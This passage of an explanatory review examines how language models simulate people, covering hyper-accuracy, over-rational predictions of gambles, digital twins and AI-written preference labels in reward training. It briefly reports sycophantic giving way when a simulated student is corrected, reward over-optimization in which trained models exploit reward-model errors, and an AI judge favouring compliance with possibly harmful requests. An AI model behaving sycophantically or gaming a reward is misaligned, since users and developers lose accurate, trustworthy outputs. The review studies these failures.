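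A simulation may produce realistic mistakes but assign them to the wrong people. Suppose 80% of strong readers and 20% of weak readers answer a question correctly. A simulation in which 50% of each group answers correctly has the right average, but it makes the question look useless for telling the groups apart. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) measured this on 502 reading questions. The popularity of each wrong option among simulated students correlated at 0.315 with its popularity among real students. The correlation was only 0.086 for whether an option attracts weaker rather than stronger students.

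Real people's mistakes also last. Someone who thinks that savings grow by the same amount every year will probably still think so next week, but a simulated person whose errors are drawn at random may not. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found this problem with political opinions. Higher temperatures, requests for diversity and invented life stories made simulated samples more varied, but with the Qwen model they tested, the simulated people's answers were only 33% to 59% as consistent as those of real respondents who answered again ten days later.

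### Telling the model what a person doesn't know

The strictest tests specify exactly what the simulated person does not know. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Dalpha, paired obscure but real things, such as the dietary supplement psyllium husk, with invented names of similar form, such as "Psyllyer humb". The prompt described a person who knew little about the field and stated that this person had never heard of the item. Five models from OpenAI and Google then rated the real and invented items on a scale from 1 to 7.

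The researchers asked the simulated people whether they knew the real items, putting 96 questions to each of two models, and none claimed to. Yet real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their invented twins, and the difference was positive for all five models. Real hazardous household chemicals scored 0.57 points lower than their invented twins on a scale about the hazard. Asking a simulated person what they know is therefore a poor check on whether the model is using its own knowledge.

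The persona prompts suppressed much of this knowledge. In a version without the statement about never having heard of the item, personas with little knowledge gave the favourable real items 3.89 on average and the invented ones 3.37, while expert personas gave the real ones 5.51. The remaining gap between real and invented items may not come entirely from knowledge. "Husk" is an ordinary English word and "humb" is not, so a real person who had never heard of either product might also prefer the first. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs are imperfectly matched and that they have no human ratings for comparison. Their questions also have no correct answer.

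*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) asked models to predict past events while ignoring everything they had learned after a certain date. The models still did better on events covered by their training than on events that were truly unknown to them, and differences in difficulty did not explain the gap. The gap persisted even when the models' written reasoning appeared to respect the date, so checking that reasoning for leaks would not have revealed the problem.

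*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) gave models a specific misconception to act out, then gave them feedback. The simulated students dropped the misconception and solved the problem from scratch, almost regardless of whether the feedback addressed their mistake. Asking the model to consider whether the feedback was relevant made no meaningful difference. Part of the reason may be that assistants tend to give way when corrected, but a real pupil who gave way wouldn't suddenly know the right method.

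### Which reason fits best

The evidence suggests that post-trained models cannot hold back the answer. In the forecasting and misconception studies, the questions had correct answers and the instructions specified what the model should leave out, but its knowledge still affected its responses. More information about the person sometimes helps, as the longer profiles did with the savings question. But Pew had already made clear in its prompt that ignorance was realistic, and personal details barely improved predictions in Psych-201. Models' patchy knowledge of human error is a separate problem that limits how accurate their stated percentages can be, and this limit looks severe on the medical exam.

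This conclusion combines results from different models and different questions. None of these studies tested one model on the same factual questions in both of the ways needed to separate the three reasons. Pew's survey would suit such a test. Researchers could ask Claude Opus 4.6 what share of Americans know that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press. An answer near the 98% of its synthetic sample would mean that the model overestimates public knowledge. If the answer were close to the true 52%, researchers could add a line to the profiles of the people who missed the question, saying they don't know what the First Amendment guarantees, and count how many of their digital twins still get it right.

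## Predicting choices that are more rational than people's

Simulated people can make decisions that are too sensible, just as they can know too many facts. For a decision, the counterpart of a correct answer is the choice that decision theory recommends. With gambles, the simplest recommendation is to maximize expected value, which is the average payoff over many repetitions. To calculate it, one multiplies each payoff x by its probability p and adds up the results:

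EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ

Suppose someone can choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, a dollar more than the sure payment, but many people would take the $5.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains such choices by how people perceive money and chance. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to their current situation, and they feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. They also give small probabilities too much weight, so they tend to take a risk for an unlikely gain, as with a lottery ticket, but pay to avoid an unlikely loss, as with insurance. When a gain is likely, they tend to avoid risk, but when a loss is likely, they tend to gamble to escape it. People also skip the calculation to save effort.

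Expected value is not a correct answer in the way that 660 °C is for aluminum's melting point. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) notes that people will still pay only a limited amount to play, and it would be odd to call them all irrational. Whether or not people are right to depart from expected value, a simulation that departs from it less often than they do misrepresents them.

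### A model's own answers

Early evidence came from puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of puzzles like this. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested language models on it and on semantic illusions, which are questions with a false detail that readers tend to miss. GPT-3 made errors that closely resembled human intuition. ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them, and the researchers called their performance hyperrational. As in the wisdom-of-crowds experiment, either greater capability or more post-training could explain the change.

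These were the models' own answers. Nobody had asked ChatGPT to predict how a typical person would answer the bat-and-ball problem, and a model could solve it while correctly predicting that most people won't.

The number-guessing game in *BehaviorBench* (2026) shows how a model can lose by assuming that people choose rationally. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the group's average wins. If all the players reason perfectly and expect the others to do the same, they all choose 0. But if real players average 36, the target is 24, and a model that chose 0 loses. To make its own best choice, the model has to accurately predict the other players' imperfect choices.

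### Predicting which gamble people choose

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions on a large scale in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. Their human data come from choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems in which people choose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. The researchers used the 9,831 problems in which participants saw the probabilities and received feedback.

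They gave the models three tasks: predict one person's choice, estimate the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, and make the choice themselves. Each task had one version in which the model answered immediately and another in which it first reasoned step by step. The table shows rank correlations for the predictions of one person's choice.

| Model | Immediate answer: match with people | Immediate answer: match with expected value | Step by step: match with people | Step by step: match with expected value |
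|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | | | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. The study's error figures imply that most people chose the gamble with the higher expected value on about 74% of problems. When it reasoned, GPT-4o predicted that people would choose that gamble on about 97% of problems.

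People usually pick the gamble with the highest expected value, so a model can match their choices moderately well just by calculating expected values. Post-trained models may have done this with the lotteries of Shapira and colleagues.

Reasoning raised every model's correlation with people's choices, but it also raised the average squared error for three of the four models tested with and without it. In a trial on 1,000 problems, models that reasoned gave the same answer on every repeat, so the researchers collected one answer per problem. A single answer amounts to predicting that either everyone or nobody will choose a gamble. When the two GPT-4 models instead estimated percentages after reasoning, their squared error fell from about 0.16 to between 0.12 and 0.13, but their estimates still had a correlation of about 0.85 with expected value.

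Immediate answers were less rational, but in a different way from people's choices. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate predictions. The best fit was a mixture in which the model mostly takes probabilities at face value but sometimes ignores them, treating a 1% chance the same as a 99% chance. For real people, the same theory combines face-value probabilities with an S-shaped distortion of them.

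Describing the person as a man or woman of a particular age made little difference. For six such groups, GPT-4o's reasoned predictions correlated at 0.96 to 0.97 with expected value and at 0.53 to 0.55 with people's choices. When the researchers asked it to predict what a monkey would choose, the correlation with expected value fell to 0.87 and the correlation with people's choices rose to 0.63. GPT-4o could evidently predict less rational choices, but it didn't do so when asked about these groups of people.

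The prompts favoured expected value, because they described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". Expected value is also an imperfect benchmark here, because participants received 10% of their winnings as a bonus but lost nothing if the result was negative. For example, a certain $1 has a higher expected value than an even chance of winning or losing $20, but the certain $1 brings a bonus of 10 cents, while the gamble brings an average bonus of $1. Some choices that count as irrational may therefore have been sensible. The prompts also explained the bonus rule, so a model that followed expected value on 97% of problems probably failed to apply the rule on some of them.

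When GPT-4o made the choice itself, the answers it gave after reasoning had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value, almost the same as the correlation for its predictions of people. The study presents this task as a simulation of human participants, but the prompt used only "you" and never mentioned a human, so the task is better read as a measure of the model's own choices. The near-identical correlations suggest that GPT-4o hardly distinguished between its own choices and a person's.

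### Inferring preferences from choices

Liu and colleagues also asked models to do the reverse and infer what people like from what they chose. They borrowed a 2017 experiment by the psychologists Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp, in which participants ranked 47 choices between bags of coloured sweets by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular colour. Someone who takes a single black sweet over a bag of four others presumably likes black a lot, while taking the only bag available reveals nothing. In another version, the items were electric shocks, so choosing one shock over several isn't evidence of a particular liking for that shock.

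Psychologists model such inferences by assuming that people choose better options more often, but not always. This is called a noisy-rational model. They then use Bayes' rule to work back from a choice to the preferences that would make it likely. Jern and colleagues found that the results of this procedure had a correlation of 0.98 with people's rankings of the sweets.

The language models couldn't rank 47 choices at once, so they compared all 1,081 pairs. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking for sweets correlated at 0.97 with people's and 0.95 with the best rational model's. For shocks, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.74. Llama 3 8B reached only 0.66 with people for sweets and 0.53 for shocks. Without reasoning, GPT-4o dropped to 0.65 and 0.51.

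The model that predicted people's choices poorly drew almost the same conclusions from other people's choices as human observers did. Liu and colleagues explain this by pointing out that people also expect others to be more rational than they are. They cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, in which people's predictions of other people's gambles were closer to expected value than their own choices were. On this account, the models have learned how people think others decide, possibly because authors and editors remove mistakes from text before publishing it.

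This would make the distortion hard to see. A researcher who reads through simulated decisions and finds them believable is checking them against the same mistaken expectation. The evidence for the explanation is indirect, however, because Liu and colleagues had no human predictions for the gambles they gave the models. The sweets also involve no probabilities, so a model could be right to assume sensible choices there and wrong to assume them for gambles. (What such an assumption does to attempts to infer human values is a later topic.)

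### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2024. More recent studies of gambling have measured models' own choices rather than their predictions of people, and those choices have moved closer to maximizing expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had models choose between a gamble and a certain amount. GPT-5.2 gambled in 99% of trials where the gamble had the higher expected value and in 3% where it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 84% and 11%, and the older GPT-4o mini in 83% and 54%. When the two options had the same expected value, GPT-5.2 gambled only 28% of the time, so it was still somewhat cautious when caution didn't lower its expected value.

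*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximize expected gains even when the prompt sets no goal, so the wording of the prompt doesn't fully explain this behaviour. The models can also calculate first and then act out an emotion. In one example, a model works out that it should gamble, then adds that "since the user wants me to show fear, I will avoid gambles".

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) suggests that people differ from reasoning models more in consistency than in their attitude to risk. It fitted a four-parameter version of prospect theory to people's and models' choices. The parameters for risk preference and probability weighting were similar in people and most models. But the fitted theory predicted the reasoning models' choices almost perfectly, while its predictions for people had a correlation only somewhat above 0.75. When losses were at stake, people chose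 almost at random, as did GPT-4.1, which answers without a separate reasoning stage. A simulation based on a reasoning model could therefore match people's average attitude to risk but lack the inconsistency of their choices.

### Hyper-rational digital twins

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether digital twins built from hundreds of a person's own answers share that person's lapses. It reports 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. The twins were based on Twin-2K-500, a dataset Olivier Toubia and colleagues had compiled from more than 2,000 Americans. Each person had answered over 500 questions on personality, economic preferences, cognitive ability and classic decision biases, which took almost two and a half hours on average. Of these people, 1,784 took part in the new studies, and GPT-4.1, acting as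 each person's twin, answered the same questions. Its prompt included an instruction to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

To measure individual accuracy, the researchers divided the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' for each outcome.

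| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1 overall.

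Peng and colleagues use the term hyper-rationality for twins that show more knowledge and fewer reasoning lapses than the people they represent. This includes hyper-accuracy about facts. Twins showed much more knowledge of marketplace fees than their human counterparts, and more knowledge of how recommendation algorithms work. They were also more likely to say that they consider future recommendations when choosing what to watch or read. In a study of quantitative intuition, the ability to make good decisions with incomplete numbers, twins picked the recommended behaviour much more often than people did.

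The remaining evidence that the twins are hyper-rational is mixed. People showed the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a clearly inferior version of it is added, and their twins did not. The twins also showed no compromise effect, which is a preference for the middle option. The authors count this as hyper-rational too, but the people in the study didn't show the effect either.

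Twins could also be less rational than people. A default effect is the tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected. Real participants showed one in a new scenario about green energy but not in a well-known one about organ donation, while their twins did the reverse. Peng and colleagues suspect leakage, in which the model had learned the published result from its training text. A researcher who tests a simulation only on famous experiments may therefore find human-like biases that disappear in a new setting.

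Correlations between twins and their human counterparts were higher for cognitive outcomes than for most others. The twins may therefore partly capture which people reason better than others, even if they overstate how well nearly everyone reasons.

### Sixteen biases, one dataset

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) used the same dataset to test whether six models reproduced 16 effects that the human participants had shown. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them.

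The models and the human participants differed especially clearly on probability matching. Suppose that 70% of the cards in a deck are red and a player has to guess the colour of each card. Always guessing red is right 70% of the time. Guessing red 70% of the time and black 30% of the time is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, but many people do something like this. Only 30% of the human participants chose the best strategy, whereas all the models did.

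In the anchoring task, participants see an arbitrary number before they estimate how many African countries there are, and their estimates shift towards it. Three of the models gave the correct figure, 54, in 93% to almost 100% of cases. Hyper-accuracy directly eliminated the bias here, because anchoring only affects people who don't know the answer.

About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine in a scenario that tests omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than harm from doing nothing. Among twins simulated by five models, refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. Whether these lower rates are more rational depends on one's view of acts and omissions, but a vaccination campaign that relied on them would badly underestimate refusal.

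Not all the results pointed towards rationality. People tend to persist with something because they have already spent money on it, which is called the sunk cost effect. In five of the six models this effect was reversed, which isn't rational either. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced the most human effects, 11 of the 16, while the older DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 reproduced 7 each.

### Where models are not more rational

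Other studies find biases in the models' own decisions. Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave several generations of models experiments designed to reveal human biases. On questions about beliefs, such as forecasts, the advanced large models often gave rational answers. On questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, answers became more human-like as models grew larger or more advanced. That seems to conflict with the results on expected value. However, the most advanced models tested were of the GPT-4 generation, and some of the questions came from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, so leakage of the kind Peng and colleagues suspect could have contributed.

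A model can be more rational than people on average and still err in the same direction. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated, with language models, experiments in which people had ordered stock or forecast demand. The models came closer to the best possible decisions than people did. But like people, they reacted too much to the latest figure when demand was stable and too little when it was shifting.

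*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review, cites evidence that models are also more susceptible than people to nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. A researcher therefore can't correct a simulation by making every simulated person somewhat less rational, because on some questions that would make them less like real people.

Reasoning can also bring models closer to people. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) asked people and models to judge the expected payoff of each of 121 games. Models that reasoned were closer than those that did not, both to the estimated optimal payoffs and to people's judgments, although on some games no model captured how much people disagreed.

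## AI-generated preference labels in place of human annotators

Developers also use language models to help train other models. They have long paid annotators to say which of two chatbot replies is better, and a language model can now do the same work for a small fraction of the price. Distorted comparisons can affect everyone who uses a model trained on them, a wider group than the researchers misled by a distorted synthetic survey.

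### From comparisons to rewards

A model that has already been trained on example replies writes two outputs for the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. This choice is a preference label. Developers train a reward model on thousands of these labels. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it gives each output a single score, the reward. Developers then train the original model to write outputs with high rewards, with the penalty described earlier for moving too far from where it started. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one.

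A widely used formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects rewards to labels. The probability that an annotator prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. This is a noisy-rational model, like the one in the previous section, for a choice between two options. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. For a single pair with many labels, the solution is:

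r(A) − r(B) = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

If 70% of people prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If simulated annotators choose A 98% of the time, the gap is ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89, more than four times as large. These percentages are hypothetical, so the difference is not a measured effect.

The formula for the end point of post-training is q(a) ∝ p(a) × exp(r(a)/λ). Suppose the model starts out writing A and B equally often. With λ at 1, it ends up writing A 70% of the time under the human labels and 98% under the simulated ones. With λ at 0.5, the figures are 84% and more than 99.9%.

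A developer could offset rewards that are too large everywhere by raising λ, but that would not restore the differences between pairs. If 95% of people prefer C to D in a second pair, the reward gaps based on human labels are 0.85 for the first pair and 2.94 for the second. If simulated annotators choose the more popular output 98% of the time for each pair, both gaps become 3.89, and the rewards no longer reflect that people were divided about the first pair and nearly unanimous about the second.

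### Labels written by an AI

AI labels became well known through *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. A model wrote answers, criticized them according to a short list of principles and revised them, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. The trained model then wrote pairs of answers, and a model chose the answer in each pair that better followed the principles. One motive was that the researchers could change the principles without collecting new human labels.

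A judge of this kind applies rules rather than simulating people, so its verdicts don't need to match a distribution of human responses. Hyper-accuracy and answer collapse can be faults only when a developer uses AI labels as a substitute for people's opinions.

The general method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared it with training on human labels for summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and found that the two methods worked about equally well. They also tried a version with no reward model, in which a language model scores each output directly during training.

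In 2026 an AI verdict is often a set of scores rather than a choice between two outputs. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe methods that use a rubric, a list of criteria such as correctness, completeness, clarity and safety. A judge, often a language model, gives the output a score sₖ on each criterion k, and the reward is a weighted sum:

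r = Σ wₖsₖ

Constitutional AI uses the same principles for every prompt, while many newer methods write a separate rubric for each one. According to the 2025 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rubrics extend this kind of training to tasks whose answers a program can't check. Preference labels are still used, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the model's training text. Rubrics make the criteria visible but don't settle how much each should count. A developer who fixes the weights decides for all users how much clarity matters relative to completeness, and users may well disagree.

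### Comparisons with a correct answer

Most preferences have no correct answer. In one comparison from a collection of human labels, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply has 356 words and the other 53. Knowing the melting point of either metal doesn't help an annotator decide which reply is better. So neither hyper-accuracy on factual questions nor over-rational predictions about gambles by itself shows that AI preference labels are distorted.

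Some comparisons depend on a fact. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a user who asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma, who had left office years before. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. An annotator who didn't know who was president might have chosen the shorter reply, which named Zuma, but a well-informed AI judge probably wouldn't have.

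An AI judge that simulates the public poorly can still be a good source of training data. When it detects an error that most people would overlook, its label is more useful than theirs to a developer who wants a truthful assistant. The same label is wrong if it is meant to record what people would choose, for example in a study of which false claims they find convincing.

No study appears to have isolated hyper-accuracy in preference training. Such a study would need pairs of outputs in which one contains an error that a known share of people miss, and would need to compare models trained on human labels for those pairs with models trained on AI labels. Researchers have instead studied the broader question of whether AI judges reproduce disagreement between annotators.

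### Noise and disagreement

A 70% vote for A could mean that 70% of people consistently prefer A and 30% consistently prefer B, or that everyone prefers A but carelessly presses the wrong button 30% of the time. The Bradley–Terry gap is 0.85 in both cases. If the annotators were careless, an AI judge that chose A 98% of the time would describe their wishes better than their own labels do, but if they had different tastes, it would nearly erase the preferences of 30% of them. A developer could tell which is true by asking the annotators again, since people who really prefer B should choose it a second time.

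*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the causes of disagreement in two collections of human labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which output was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even without counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely reasons for disagreement, often more than one per pair.

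| Likely reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes by annotators. Hyper-accuracy could matter directly in the last row, because annotators may miss an error or differ about how serious it is. A difference in length gives two people a sensible reason to disagree, but it doesn't prove that either would give the same label again, so some of these disagreements could still come from carelessness.

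### Whether AI judges reflect disagreement

Ideally, an AI judge would call more ties when people are divided, or at least favour the more popular output less strongly. Zhang and colleagues gave both collections to a language model with the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chatbots. On MultiPref, the model named a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of those on which they were divided, but in only 42.6% of the pairs that most annotators considered a tie. It could evidently recognize replies of similar quality, but not pairs that would divide people. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner slightly less often when annotators were divided (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%).

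When people disagreed about whether it was better to carry out a potentially harmful request or refuse it, the judge chose the reply that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model trained on such labels would learn to favour compliance in cases where the annotators were divided.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict disagreement when asked to. The models estimated what share of annotators would give each label in five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and the HelpSteer2 preferences. To reduce the effect of careless labelling, the researchers kept only items with more than three labels. They also made a subset of contested items, in which at least two annotators disagreed with the majority and the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators.

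The models were poor at predicting which randomly chosen HelpSteer2 pairs would divide people. The average correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.14 when conventional chatbots answered immediately, 0.18 when they first reasoned step by step, and 0.14 for reasoning models, which developers had trained with rewards for correct answers. No model exceeded 0.23. On the contested pairs, the average errors in the predicted shares were 27, 20 and 24 percentage points respectively. Predicting 50% every time would have been off by at most 17 points on any contested pair. The models were not told that the researchers had selected these pairs for being contested, but errors this large mean that they often predicted much more agreement than there was, or a majority for the wrong side.

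Across all five datasets, reasoning models came closer to the human distribution than comparable chatbots in only 18% of comparisons on contested items. To find out why, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases from the hate speech and emotion datasets. In 85% of them, the reasoning models focused on the annotation guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chatbots took people's different backgrounds into account. This fits the evidence from earlier sections that rewarding models for correct answers makes them worse at predicting people who disagree. It could also be a side effect of asking about guidelines, which people comparing two chatbot replies may barely consult.

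Larger models were better at predicting the majority's label in 87% of the settings tested, but better at predicting the distribution of labels on contested items in only 57%. Choosing the most capable model as a judge may therefore improve agreement with the majority while doing little to represent the minority's views.

Developers normally collect AI preference labels as single verdicts, which makes the problem worse. Ni and colleagues found that a model's stated percentages reflected disagreement much better than repeated single verdicts did, as Meister and colleagues had found for surveys. Single verdicts were better at identifying the majority's label.

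Some studies find that models are less consistent or less certain where humans disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models classified texts that human coders had also classified. The models' average agreement with a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. On the ambiguous texts, the models also disagreed more with one another, and small changes to the prompt altered more of their classifications. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) likewise reports that models are less certain about questions on which annotators agree less. In most mismatches between model and human answers, the model chose "unknown" or "hard to say" where a person had taken a side.

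Those two studies cover classification and legal interpretation, and the legal questions included an explicit way to express doubt. The studies suggest that models have some information about where people will disagree. A developer who uses one judge, one prompt and a forced choice between two outputs will discard most of that information.

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5's ratings of computer code had nearly the same distribution as experts' ratings on most criteria. As with synthetic respondents, similar distributions don't mean the individual ratings match.

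### The case for AI labels

The simplest argument for AI-generated preference labels is that they cost less than human ones. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,000 comparisons cost about $300 from crowdworkers and $12 from language models. A model also doesn't get tired or bored, and a developer can have it relabel an entire collection after changing the instructions.

AI judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, especially when the criteria are specific. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators checked whether chatbot responses violated particular rules. They agreed with the AI judge 86.7% of the time and with one another 88.9% of the time.

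On more subjective tasks, an AI judge can represent the majority better than a typical person does. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared a judge with 288 people. Two people chose the same option only 56% of the time, while the judge matched the majority 72% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because matching a majority is easier than matching one individual. But if two people agree 56% of the time on a two-way choice, the average person can match the majority of a large group at most about 67% of the time, which is still slightly below the judge's 72%.

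A high score of this kind is no evidence that the judge reflects disagreement, because a judge that always chose the majority's favourite would score 100%. Such a judge would be ideal for a developer who wants the single reply that pleases the most users, but it couldn't show how many users that reply will disappoint.

Consistency also helps only if the verdicts are good. As with a crowd's guesses, averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists several systematic errors that AI judges make, including sensitivity to the prompt's wording and the order of the outputs. Using more judges may not help. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot replies, the majority vote of eight AI judges was less accurate than one small model trained on human preferences.

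When several AI judges make the same apparent error, the human label may be at fault. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three AI judges all disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Each human vote came from a single user, who may have preferred a reply that most people would consider worse, so the study doesn't treat the result as proof of a shared bias. More votes on the same comparisons would show whether the user or the judges were unusual.

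### What AlpacaFarm did with noise

AlpacaFarm (2023) is still one of the most informative tests of what happens when simulated annotators are too consistent. Dubois and colleagues built it so researchers could develop training methods without paying for human labels each time. Their simulator therefore had to reproduce the results of training on human labels, including the problems.

Their first simulated annotator was GPT-4 with a single prompt. It agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. But it was much more consistent than people. When the researchers compared one label with the majority of other labels from the same source, the average error was 0.35 for people and 0.10 for GPT-4.

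To add variety, they built a pool of 13 simulated annotators. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used text-davinci-003, with different prompts, examples and output formats. They instructed two of the GPT-4 annotators to prefer long and short outputs respectively. The pool's error was 0.26, still lower than people's. For training, the researchers also reversed 25% of the labels at random, which raised it to 0.43. (Reversing a quarter of the labels has the same effect as replacing half of them with coin tosses, so this noise also halved the cost.)

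The noise was meant to reproduce over-optimization. A reward model only estimates what people want, and it scores some outputs higher than they deserve. A model trained to maximize the reward gradually learns to produce those outputs. Its replies improve at first, but after a point they get worse while the reward keeps rising. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the results as repetitive, overly long or stylistically exaggerated text.

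Dubois and colleagues trained a small model, LLaMA 7B, on labels from people, from the noisy pool and from the single GPT-4 annotator. They tracked how often its replies beat those of text-davinci-003. With labels from people or the noisy pool, this win rate rose and then fell as training continued. With labels from the GPT-4 annotator, it did not fall, so a researcher who relied on them would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer than it can with human labels.

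Further tests showed that the random reversals caused most of this effect. When the model wrote many replies and kept the one with the highest reward, the win rate kept rising with the number of replies, whether the labels came from GPT-4 alone or from the 13 annotators without added noise. Reversing 25% of the labels produced over-optimization, but reversing 17.5% did not. Reversed labels probably teach the reward model false patterns, which the trained model then exploits.

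This could suggest that consistent labels are safer, but GPT-4 both wrote the labels and judged the replies, so a preference peculiar to GPT-4 would have counted as an improvement. A fairer test is to have people judge the trained models.

| Training | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| No preference training | 44% |
| Noisy simulated pool | 43% |

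The noisy labels, designed to resemble human ones, gave no improvement. The consistent GPT-4 labels helped, though less than human labels did. Noisy labels are therefore useful for studying how training on human labels goes wrong, but not for making a better assistant.

Human labels gave the best results despite being much less consistent than GPT-4's, so they must have contained something useful that GPT-4's lacked. That may have been only the annotators' taste, since the people who judged the replies came from the same pool of 16 crowdworkers who had written the training labels. They preferred the longer of two outputs 62% of the time.

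The added noise also did not imitate real disagreement. If a simulated annotator chooses A 98% of the time, reversing a random quarter of its labels lowers the share to 74% and the reward gap from 3.89 to 1.05. That is close to the human gap of 0.85 for a pair on which people split 70 to 30, but the reversals lower the gap just as much for a pair on which 98% of people agree. Random reversals can bring the average reward gap down to a human level, but they make every pair look contested to a similar degree.

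### Disagreement that the reward model loses

Training on human labels can also ignore disagreement. Developers often reduce several labels for a pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. If 70% of people prefer A, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators will prefer it 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on every individual label, but these were no better at separating divisive pairs from pairs that annotators agreed on. The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing would score 0.5. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. They give each output a single number, and two nearly equal numbers can mean either that everyone is indifferent or that half the users strongly prefer one output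 and half strongly prefer the other.

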